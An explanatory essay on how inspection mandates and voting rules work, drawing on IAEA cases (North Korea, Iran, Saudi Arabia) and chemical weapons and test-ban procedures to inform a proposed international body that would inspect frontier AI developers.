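# Mandates and voting rules for an international body that inspects AI developers

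## How inspection mandates and voting rules work

In an international inspection, staff of an international organisation visit a site inside a state to check whether the state, or a company or laboratory under its laws, follows an agreed rule. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure uranium and plutonium in civilian plants. Other bodies inspect chemical works, or assess a state's aviation safety or its controls on money laundering. Each team works under an inspection mandate, the legal authority that sets who may send it, where it may go, what it may see and what it may conclude. If member states decide some of these matters by vote, the organisation also needs a voting rule. Researchers have proposed a comparable body for frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

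International law gives each state authority over its own territory, so a foreign official needs permission to inspect a plant or an office there. This permission usually comes from the host state, the state where the inspected site or company is located. A government can consent once, by ratifying a treaty that provides for visits, or each time, by inviting a team. The UN Security Council can also issue a binding decision that orders a state to admit inspectors against its government's wishes. Even that power rests on earlier consent, because every UN member agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Even with legal authority, inspectors can enter without force only if the host state's officials let them in.

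Early international organisations decided everything by unanimity, on the doctrine that "no state could be bound without its consent". The wording comes from a 1980 article by the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, quoted in *lit review of some international organisations* on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the Forethought version of that review, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the move away from unanimity came with the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. States accepted majority votes there because the unions had little authority and were usually run by technical experts, who were more willing than diplomats to accept defeat in a vote. The review is an informal one that took about 20 hours and relied partly on language models, so it is more reliable on broad patterns than on single treaties.

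### Five decisions in a mandate

A mandate has to settle five separate decisions and can give each to a different body, so control of the inspectors may be divided among several bodies.

1. Creating the team. A treaty or a resolution sets up the inspectorate and says which rules it checks, in which states, and who pays.
2. Sending it. Someone has to decide that a team goes to this site on this date.
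3. Access on site. Inspectors and hosts have to know which rooms, records, machines and employees the team may see. Many mandates allow managed access, under which the host may shield secrets as long as it still shows that it complies.
4. The finding. Inspectors report facts, and somebody must then judge whether the facts amount to a breach.
5. The consequence. A breach may lead to a published report, a loss of rights in the organisation, a referral to the Security Council or nothing at all.

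Member states do not vote on most inspections. In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared site under a standing agreement, which the member states have already approved by ratifying it. The secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, plans these visits much as a tax office plans audits. Disputes over access to a laboratory rarely go to a vote either. They have to be resolved within hours, so the people on site must settle them under the treaty's terms.

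States vote when they create an inspection team by resolution, elect the director-general, approve the budget, or when someone wants a non-routine visit. The best-known non-routine visit is the challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection requested by one state that suspects another of a breach. States also vote on whether a finding amounts to a breach and on what follows from it. Most of these votes take place in a governing council, the smaller body of member states that acts between full conferences.

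The five decisions affect one another. If a host refuses access, the inspectors have no facts to report, and a mandate with no provision for refusal would reward it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to the remedy in nuclear non-proliferation: others can presume that a state that won't cooperate has something to hide, and the agreement can define refusal as a violation in its own right. The inspectors can then report a dispute about access as a finding, and the council can vote on it.

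### The voting rules

| Rule | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | A decision passes if no member objects, so one objection blocks it | Turkey held up NATO's planning for operations over Libya in March 2011 |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | The IAEA's Board of Governors settles most questions this way |
| Qualified majority | A fixed share above half | Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) need three-quarters to waive an obligation |
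| Veto | A named member can block a decision alone | Any of the five permanent members can stop a Security Council resolution that the other fourteen support |
| Weighted voting | Members hold different numbers of votes | The United States has about a sixth of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), enough to block changes that need 85 per cent |
| Vote to start | An inspection happens only if enough members approve it | The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, not yet in force, requires this for on-site inspections |
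| Vote to stop | An inspection happens unless enough members reject it | The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this to challenge inspections |

A voting rule must also specify the base from which a majority is counted. Suppose that in a council of 35, 13 members vote yes, 12 vote no and 10 abstain. The motion passes if the rule counts only members present and voting, since 13 is more than half of 25. It fails if the rule counts all members, since it then needs 18 votes. *Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule 2005) treats majorities of all members as a distinct type of rule. Under such a rule, an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. Diplomats abstain frequently, often to avoid offending a larger state, so the choice of base can matter as much as the choice of fraction.

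The last two rows of the table cover what happens when members cannot agree, which is separate from the size of the majority. Suppose a council of 40 splits over a requested inspection, with 15 for, 15 against and 10 abstaining, and the rule requires a majority of all members. Neither side has the 21 votes it needs, so the inspection does not happen if it takes a vote to start it, but goes ahead if it takes a vote to stop it. The WTO goes furthest in making decisions hard to stop. As Forethought notes, a ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless there is a consensus against it, and that consensus would have to include the state that won.

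Many councils go years without a vote, but their consensus often includes members who disagree and know they would be outvoted. When the IMF's executive board agrees "by consensus", directors with enough votes to carry the decision support it, and the others see little point in forcing a count. A state that expects to lose will usually bargain for changes in the wording and then stop objecting. This works only if the rules provide for a vote when consensus fails. Where they do not, as in NATO, a single objector can block a decision for as long as it likes.

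### What a stricter rule costs

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) gives the standard account of the trade-off between two costs of a voting rule. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to assemble enough votes. Exploitation costs are the losses that outvoted states bear. As the required majority rises from one half towards unanimity, decision costs rise because more states must agree, and exploitation costs fall because fewer states can be outvoted.

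Unanimity can block measures that would benefit the group overall, while a simple majority can pass measures that would harm it. In a hypothetical group of ten states, a measure would bring nine of them a gain of 1 each and the tenth a loss of 3, for a net gain of 6. Under unanimity, the tenth state blocks the measure unless the others pay it at least 3, and it may hold out for far more because the others stand to gain 9. Under majority rule, the measure passes at once. If six states instead gain 1 each and four lose 3 each, the group loses 6 overall. A simple majority still passes that measure, but a two-thirds rule, which requires seven votes, stops it.

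Inspections fit this theory poorly because they reassure everyone but intrude on only one state. If decisions require unanimity and the suspected state may vote, it can veto its own inspection. The theory also assumes that nothing happens until enough members approve. If inspections instead go ahead unless enough members vote to stop them, a higher threshold makes them harder to block, which protects the inspectorate at the suspected state's expense.

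Posner and Sykes expect groups of states to accept lower voting thresholds if their members are patient or have similar interests, since states with similar interests have less to fear from one another. In a passage reproduced in the *lit review of some international organisations*, they explain that international courts can decide by a simple majority of the judges because both parties have usually consented to the proceedings beforehand, and because any other rule would favour one side and give the other a reason to stay away. A governing council that judges inspection findings is in a similar position if every member has accepted inspection in advance, but in a much weaker one if a majority tries to extend inspection to a state that never accepted it.

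Posner and Sykes find every existing system unsatisfactory in some way, and they blame the intellectual difficulty of designing a good one more than the selfishness of great powers. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so that a state can show how strongly it feels about an issue. They concede that it may be too new or unusual for early use.

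### What states have chosen

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, looked for the original voting rules of 334 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found them for 266. As Forethought rounds their figures, about 45 per cent of the organisations began with majority voting (simple or qualified), 35 per cent with unanimity and 20 per cent with weighted voting.

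In Blake and Payton's statistical model, an organisation's subject matter makes a large difference to its voting rule. A focus on international security raises the probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points, which they read as states keeping a veto where their core interests are at stake. Weighted voting is found in organisations that would be pointless without certain members. Being a bank or fund raises its probability by 76 points, being a commodity organisation raises it by 30, and having a major power among the founders adds a further eight. The founders' level of democracy made no significant difference.

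Larger organisations, by contrast, are less likely to require unanimity. In the model, an organisation outside these special categories has about an even chance of using unanimity with five founding members, about a one in four chance with fifteen, and almost no chance above forty, where the probability of majority voting exceeds 90 per cent. A worldwide inspectorate would be both a security body and a large one, so the two findings suggest opposite voting rules for it.

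The security finding also needs caution because Blake and Payton coded only the regular business of each organisation's supreme body, whereas a smaller council with its own rules usually votes on inspections. The security category is broad too, and members of an alliance that commits troops have different reasons for wanting a veto than members of an agency that checks nuclear fuel. The IAEA has used majority voting from the start. The data do suggest that founders seldom get a second chance to choose a voting rule, because the founding treaty sets it and members almost never replace one system with another.

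Voting practice can still change when the written rules do not. Gould (2016) examines the growing use of consensus in international organisations and notes that Blake and Payton's data do not code consensus explicitly. In a survey summarised by Forethought, about 1,000 delegates from some 50 organisations rated problem-solving lower in bodies that decide by consensus.

Australia, the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, demanded unanimity as a condition of joining, and the other founders gave way. More often, states give up the veto and ask for the right to withdraw in return. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that withdrawal clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. They see the clause as insurance for weaker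 states against later changes of policy. In an inspectorate, however, it would let a state with something to hide leave before the inspectors arrive, unless the treaty imposes a long notice period and inspections continue during it.

### Four objections in the name of sovereignty

Governments that resist inspection nearly always appeal to sovereignty, but the word covers at least four complaints, and each calls for a different answer.

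One complaint is that the state never consented to this inspection or to this body. It concerns who created the team and who sent it. The complaint is strongest when a majority imposes a team on a non-member, and weakest when the state has ratified a treaty that provides for exactly this visit.

A government may also fear that inspectors will take home military designs or a company's trade secrets, even if it accepts the rule and the inspectorate. No voting rule solves this problem, but managed access and technical measures can help. Baker and colleagues look for ways to check an AI developer's claims while protecting its models, data and code from theft.

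Governments also complain that the people who judge them are biased because they are rivals or answer to rivals. This is the fear of exploitation in Posner and Sykes's theory, and both strong and weak states have it. Developed countries protested against majority voting in the negotiations on the law of the sea because developing countries would outnumber them. Developing countries complain that the World Bank's weighted votes favour the friends of its creditors. A state that raises this objection cares most about the council seats, the inspectors' nationalities and the majority required for a finding.

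The last complaint is that the mandate may grow beyond what states agreed to. A state that accepts a narrow check today may face a much wider one in ten years, either because the mandate is reinterpreted or because the state loses a vote. This worry has some basis, as the IMF has become considerably more involved in its members' economies since the 1940s. High thresholds for amendments partly address the complaint, but they do not stop a secretariat from interpreting its existing powers broadly.

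### When the inspected party is an AI company

Most frontier developers are private companies, but a treaty binds states. A government that ratifies an inspection treaty must therefore pass a law requiring its companies to admit inspectors, or its consent will have little effect. A company may also invite foreign evaluators in when its government has signed no treaty, as some already do with the British government's AI institute, but it can withdraw that consent at any time. There may also be more than one host state, since a developer with its headquarters in one country can train its models in a data centre in another.

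Chemical and nuclear inspectors also visit private firms, so there is precedent for inspecting companies. There is less precedent for what AI inspectors would have to check. Baker and colleagues divide the work into checking that developers used large numbers of AI chips as they declared, and checking that there are no undeclared uses on that scale. Standing agreements and routine visits suit the first task. The second requires access to undeclared sites, and that part of a mandate is subject to votes and objections.

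Parallels are harder to find for the small number of host states, since the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. In a worldwide council with equal votes, nearly every member would be voting on inspections it will never undergo, and the two main hosts would have good reason to object on grounds of bias. Blake and Payton's argument about banks and commodity bodies applies here: states whose membership is indispensable can credibly threaten to stay out, and use the threat to get more votes.

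Intelsat, which built the first worldwide satellite communications system, is an example of such bargaining. It began in 1964 with the United States far ahead of everyone else. Under the compromise Forethought describes, the most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent if members could not agree unanimously, so the Americans needed some European support. For certain urgent matters, such as the budget, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, which the Americans could get without Europe.

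The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, was less successful, and the United States stayed out even after members revised the rules in 1994. The revision divided the council into chambers of states with similar interests, and any chamber could block a decision. The United States would have sat in a chamber of four and needed the support of only two of the other three states to block a measure. Forethought attributes its absence to the lack of weighted votes. Posner and Sykes find the failure to reach a deal puzzling and suspect that the United States was holding out for better terms, since nobody could yet mine the seabed at a profit.

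## Nuclear inspections: standing agreements and a board that votes by majority

When governments negotiated the IAEA's founding treaty in 1956, a few of them held almost all the world's nuclear technology, much as the United States later did with satellites. These leading states got guaranteed seats on the Board of Governors, the agency's governing council, but no veto, and each governor has one vote. Each year the outgoing board gives 13 of the 35 seats to the members most advanced in atomic technology, and in practice the largest nuclear states never lose theirs. The General Conference, which includes all members, elects the other 22.

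The Board approves each state's inspection agreement once, and routine visits then need no vote. The Board intervenes mainly when something has gone wrong.

### Four layers of access

The Statute, in force since 1957, authorizes the agency to apply safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material is not used in weapons. Article XII lists broad powers for inspectors, including access at all times to places, data and people, but these powers apply only as far as a state has agreed to them.

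A separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs such an agreement accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises are not required to sign one, but they voluntarily admit inspectors to some civilian plants. They include the United States and China, the two main host states for AI.

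A state with a comprehensive agreement declares its nuclear material and hands over the designs of its plants. Inspectors then measure the material, read the plant's records of it, and check seals and cameras. They may normally visit only the points in each plant that the state and the agency have agreed on beforehand. The state can also reject individual inspectors, though the director-general may refer repeated refusals to the Board.

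The weakness of this arrangement is that inspectors routinely see only what a state has declared, even though the state must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to ones they had been inspecting.

The Board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which no state has to sign. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must let inspectors into any building on a nuclear site. The agency can also ask to take environmental samples, such as wipes of dust, at other places it names. If the state cannot allow that, it may offer a nearby location or another way to resolve the agency's concern. The Protocol also includes managed access.

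Special inspections are an older power, included in the comprehensive agreement. If the secretariat considers a state's information inadequate, it can request access to additional places, declared or not. The two sides must consult at once, and inspectors can enter only if the state agrees. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay, even if the request is still in dispute.

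| Layer | Sites it opens | Notice | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (1957) | None without a further agreement | None fixed | The state, by agreeing |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement (1972 model) | Declared plants, at agreed points | 24 hours for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, usually a week elsewhere; some visits unannounced | Secretariat |
| Additional Protocol (1997 model) | Any place on a nuclear site; other places for samples | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site | Secretariat |
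| Special inspection | Any relevant place, if the host agrees | As soon as possible after consultation | Secretariat asks; the Board can press the host to comply |

The secretariat therefore needs no vote to request a special inspection, and the procedure includes no vote to stop one. If the Board votes for the request and the host state still refuses, the inspectors cannot enter. But the vote gives the request the Board's authority, so continued refusal becomes grounds for a finding against the state.

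### The Board's voting rules

The Statute, as reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), requires two-thirds of the governors present and voting to set the budget. The board decides other questions by a majority of those present and voting, and can add subjects to the two-thirds list by the same majority. In practice, the governors also expect a candidate for director-general to win two-thirds. The General Conference needs two-thirds to amend the Statute or to suspend a member that persistently violates it.

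Two-thirds of all governors, or 24 of the 35, must be present for a vote, and abstentions do not count as votes. If 24 governors attended and 15 abstained, the board could find a state in breach by five votes to four.

Inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the matter to the Board. If a simple majority agrees that a breach has occurred, the Board calls on the state to correct it. Under Article XII.C, the Board must also report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Under the model safeguards agreement, the Board may also make a report if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, even without proof of a diversion.

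The Board can, on its own, cut off technical help and demand the return of material the agency supplied. Anything stronger depends on the Security Council, where a resolution needs nine votes and no veto. A state that thinks the Board has misjudged it has little recourse. It can take most disputes over its safeguards agreement to arbitration, but the model agreement exempts a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has not been diverted.

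### North Korea, 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples from the Yongbyon plant pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two nearby sites that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Samples from them could have settled the matter, but North Korea called the sites military and kept the inspectors out.

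On 9 February 1993 the director-general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused and objected that the agency was relying on an enemy's intelligence. On 25 February the Board, whose members had seen the photographs in closed session, backed Blix without a vote and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice.

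On 1 April the Board voted 28 to two, with four abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted no. The referral came 51 days after the request. In May the Council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China abstained.

Talks with the United States did more. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. Inspectors kept limited access to declared plants but never entered the two disputed sites. When the Board cut off technical help in June 1994, North Korea left the IAEA within days. A deal with the United States that October froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It was still expanding its uranium enrichment in November 2026, according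 to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

The special inspection procedure turned a technical question about samples into an open refusal, which governments could judge without knowing chemistry. But the experience seems to have discouraged later use of the procedure. Romania had welcomed a special inspection in 1992, yet in the three decades after 1993 no director-general formally demanded one, even when Syria kept inspectors away from sites suspected of links to a reactor that Israel had bombed.

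### Iran, June 2025 to November 2026

Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974, and the dispute that led to the Board's finding against it began before the recent wars. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran never declared and spent years asking for an explanation (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, but put off the report to the Security Council. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new plant at Isfahan for enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, at about 90 per cent enrichment, material for bombs. According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, inspectors had planned to make their first visit to the plant on 13 June, the day Israel began its bombing campaign.

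The United States joined the strikes, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors regained some access within months. The IAEA (2025) told its governors that by November 2025 inspectors had visited many of the facilities that were not attacked, but none of those that were bombed.

On 20 November 2025 the Board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium and the condition of the bombed sites. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* reports a vote of 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted no. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025), Iran's ambassador, blamed the situation on the American and Israeli attacks. Iran also cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections that it had made with Director-General Rafael Grossi in Cairo two months earlier.

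A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 10 June the Board passed another resolution telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The resolution could complicate American peace talks with Tehran, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). Two weeks later President Trump threatened to halt those talks unless Iran let inspectors in, and Iran's foreign ministry replied that it had no immediate plans for visits. In South China Morning Post's *‘War of words’ won’t stop Iran nuclear inspections, says IAEA* (2026), Grossi dismissed the exchange as a war of words and said he expected inspections to resume.

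On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger again voted against. The Board had the same 35 members as in November 2025, because new members take their seats after the General Conference in late September, so a net four governments had moved from abstaining to voting yes. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the resolution also supported a diplomatic settlement. That may have made it easier for hesitant governments to accept. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. President Pezeshkian said afterwards that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

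Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor that month, but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran, China and Russia say that Iran authorised every inspection scheduled at Bushehr in 2026, while the Western governments said in September that the agency had entered no declared facility since June. Both statements can be true if the agency had scheduled no visit to Bushehr for the summer.

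In a report before the November Board meeting, Grossi proposed a gradual return. News.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab* reports that he suggested technical talks and asked for a status report on the plants that had not been attacked. Iran refused, citing among its reasons a new American reward of up to 20 million dollars for information about its nuclear programme. The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms at up to 60 per cent, was based on information from June 2025.

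### Iran's objection and the reply to it

At the November meeting, Iran, China and Russia said inspectors could fully return only if the attacks stopped, the threats ended, and Iran received credible assurances that neither would recur. Al-Manar, the television channel of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, reported their statement in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. The three governments argued that the attacks had made normal safeguards unworkable at the bombed plants, and cited the visits to Bushehr as proof of good faith.

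Iran also believes the United States has access to the information inspectors collect, and fears it could use that information to choose targets, according to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an Iranian account hostile to the Western position. Iran's mission in Vienna called the Board's findings "ultra vires", meaning beyond its powers, and accused the Board of abusing its procedures, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions": mission*.

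The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in a joint statement, quoted by ABNA, that Grossi had repeatedly given assurances that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the damaged plants, and that it was up to Iran to change course. They had made their case more fully in September in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), where they accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections but held that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. They also complained that Iran had sent no information on any declared facility and had not told the agency exactly where the Isfahan plant was.

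The Western governments have the better case on the text of the agreement. No clause in the model agreement lets a state suspend inspections after an attack. A state may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it believes that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but Iran has not left. General treaty law can excuse a state from doing what is physically impossible, but only while it remains impossible. That might cover entry to a collapsed tunnel, but it is much harder to apply to a visit to an undamaged plant or to a written account of where the uranium went.

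The Western reply is weaker on Iran's security. An assurance that inspectors can safely enter a building does not address who will read their report. Grossi reports to the governors, and one of them represents a state that has bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The agency must protect confidential information, but the negotiators of the 1972 text hardly planned for a Board member attacking a state under inspection. Inspectors need to know where the Isfahan plant is, and an attacker would want that information too. Iran's conditions, however, would let any threatened state exclude inspectors for as long as the threat lasted, and the resulting suspicion could make an attack more likely.

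The two sides also disagree about whether the Board had to report Iran at all. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors described the report as a mandatory step that the Board had postponed. Iran, China and Russia replied that the report had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter. Article XII.C imposes a duty to report but sets no deadline, and the Board had let five meetings pass without reporting Iran. It had also found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but waited more than four months, until February 2006, to report it. The Board therefore seems to have had a duty to report Iran, but the majority made a political choice about when to do so.

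### Saudi Arabia's negotiated terms

At the same November meeting, the Board approved an inspection text for Saudi Arabia, according to diplomats quoted by Reuters in *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, published by The Times of Israel. The text accompanies a planned US-Saudi agreement on civil nuclear cooperation, which American lawmakers had not yet approved. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but has not signed the Additional Protocol.

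Under the terms reported in The Straits Times' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, inspectors may go to any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. These notice periods match the Additional Protocol's, but the terms omit the Protocol's access to undeclared places. Saudi Arabia undertakes to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel only on covered sites, but inspectors limited to those sites cannot check that it does neither elsewhere. They would need a special inspection to investigate a suspected hidden plant.

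Grossi defended the text as "very satisfactory" and said he hoped more states would adopt the Protocol. Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA* reports that he also said the agency would have access to any Saudi site for making or reprocessing nuclear fuel, and that the kingdom had accepted additional checks voluntarily. The text lets the agency check more than the comprehensive agreement alone would, and Saudi Arabia had no duty to offer it. But the crown prince has said his country will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does, and a state with such a plan would have the most reason to build at sites the text doesn't cover.

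Grossi was also running for UN secretary-general, and the United States could veto his appointment. His candidacy gives other states a reason to doubt his judgement, even if it is sound, and the head of an inspectorate needs their confidence when negotiating a mandate. States could make a similar complaint of bias about the contrast with Iran. In September the United States criticised Iran for ignoring demands to apply the Additional Protocol, and two months later it asked the Board to accept a Saudi text without one. The cases differ because the demands on Iran followed from findings against it, and the Board has made no finding against Saudi Arabia.

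### What the majorities achieved

The voting rule's effect is easier to see across several decisions, including the two that first sent Iran's case to the Security Council twenty years earlier.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea in non-compliance and reported | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| September 2005 | Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Iran reported | 27 | 3 | 5 |
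| June 2025 | Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran told to account for its uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| September 2026 | Iran reported | 23 | 3 | 8 |

All six decisions would also have passed with a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, because few governors vote no. If the rule counted all 35 governors, a simple majority would need 18 votes, and both decisions of 2025 got 19. A two-thirds majority would need 24, and only the decisions of April 1993 and February 2006 would have passed. The report of September 2026 would have failed by one vote. If permanent members of the Security Council also had a veto on the Board, China alone would have blocked four of the six.

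Because the Board votes by ordinary majority, it could reach findings that major powers opposed and keep its formal demand for access in place through two wars. The votes did not get inspectors into the North Korean waste sites or the bombed Iranian plants. Access shrank in both countries after the Board acted, but in Iran the bombing began a day after the June 2025 finding, so nobody can clearly separate the effects of the vote and the attack there.

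A large majority on the Board did not guarantee action by the Security Council. North Korea's referral had the widest support of the three, but the Council responded only with a request. Russia and China voted with the majority to refer Iran in February 2006, and the Council later ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not comply. Both countries voted no in 2026. Three referrals are too few to establish a firm rule, but the permanent members' positions appear to affect the outcome more than the number of governors in favour.

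Bushehr stayed open to inspectors for reasons unrelated to the voting. Russia built the reactor and supplies its fuel, and Iran let inspectors return in August 2025 because it wanted them present when it replaced the fuel.

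## Challenge inspections: a vote to stop against a vote to start

At the IAEA, only the secretariat can ask for a special inspection, and it has hardly ever done so. Two treaties negotiated in the 1990s gave governments a similar power. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 includes a similar right to request an inspection when a nuclear explosion is suspected, but the inspection needs a vote to start.

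Only the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is in force. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not, including the United States and China.

### The arithmetic of the two councils

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article IX, its Executive Council has 12 hours after receiving a request for a challenge inspection to reject it. Rejection requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and those members must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The accusing and accused states take no part in the decision.

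The test-ban treaty provides for a 51-member council. Under the text published by the Centre for International Law as *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), the council must decide on an inspection request within 96 hours, and approval requires at least 30 votes. Members can withhold approval for any reason. The accuser and the accused may join the debate but not vote, according to the copy kept by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect.

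| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop | 30 to start |
| Deadline for the council | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Result if every member abstains | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Abstentions an inspection can survive | All 41 | 21 |
| Members who can settle the matter by not voting | 11 can save the inspection | 22 can block it |
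| The same, if accuser and accused both have seats | 9 others can save it | 20 others can block it |

The last row follows from how the treaties count votes. Both require a fixed number of votes, regardless of who may vote, so a seat held by the accuser or the accused has the same effect as an abstention. This makes an inspection more likely to go ahead in the chemical council, where votes are needed to stop it, and less likely in the test-ban council, where votes are needed to start it.

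The IAEA votes on Iran show how demanding the test-ban rule is. It requires 30 of 51 members, or about 59 per cent, which is equivalent to 21 votes on the IAEA's 35-member Board. Both Board decisions of 2025 got 19 votes and would have failed. Under the chemical weapons rule, opponents would have needed 27 votes to stop an inspection, and they never had more than three. Those governments were voting on findings and demands, and might have voted differently on sending a team, but three votes is far short of 27.

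### Why the test-ban council has to approve

A test-ban inspection is much more intrusive than a chemical weapons inspection. It can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days, with an extension of up to 70 more, whereas a chemical weapons team has 84 hours at one site. States with military secrets therefore had more to fear from a bad-faith request. China wanted a two-thirds majority of 34 votes, and the threshold of 30 was a late compromise between that and a simple majority of 26.

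Delay also does less harm to the evidence of a nuclear test than to evidence at a chemical plant. The plant's operators can move or destroy incriminating material within days. An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity, and some of the radioactive gas it releases remains detectable for weeks. The test-ban treaty also sets up a worldwide network of seismic and other stations. An inspection request must be based on data from these stations or on technical intelligence that a state gathered lawfully, so council members would have measurements to look at before they voted.

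The default changes once the team is in the country. The team reports within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all members, 26, vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling and any extension beyond 60 days each need 26 votes in favour. If the inspectors themselves recommend stopping early, the inspection ends unless 34 members vote to continue. The negotiators thus set the default for each decision according to how intrusive the next step would be and who was asking for it.

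### A chemical challenge inspection from request to report

Suppose state A suspects that a factory in state B makes nerve agent. The steps below come from Article IX and the Convention's Verification Annex, a set of technical rules.

1. State A sends its request to the council and the director-general at the same time. It names the rule it thinks B has broken and gives the information behind its suspicion. The director-general checks that the request is complete and starts preparing a team.
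2. The council has its 12 hours to stop the inspection. Preparations continue meanwhile, because its deliberations may not delay the process.
3. At least 12 hours before the team lands, the director-general tells B and the council which site it will inspect. State A has drawn a perimeter around the site. In the part of the Annex reproduced by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, the line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence.
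4. The director-general issues the inspection mandate, which has to conform with A's request. The secretariat can't widen the search or quietly narrow it.
5. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, B must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site. Inspectors can then watch the exits themselves.
6. B may propose a different perimeter and bargain over it. It has to bring the team to the site within 36 hours of arrival and let it inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours, or four and a half days.
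7. The team inspects for up to 84 hours, unless B agrees to more. State A may send an observer. B can refuse the observer, but the refusal goes into the report.
8. B sees a draft report within 20 days of the inspection, and the final version follows within 30. It contains the facts and an assessment of how far B cooperated, and every member state receives it.
9. The council considers whether B broke the Convention and whether A abused its right to ask. If A did, the council can examine whether A should bear some of the cost.

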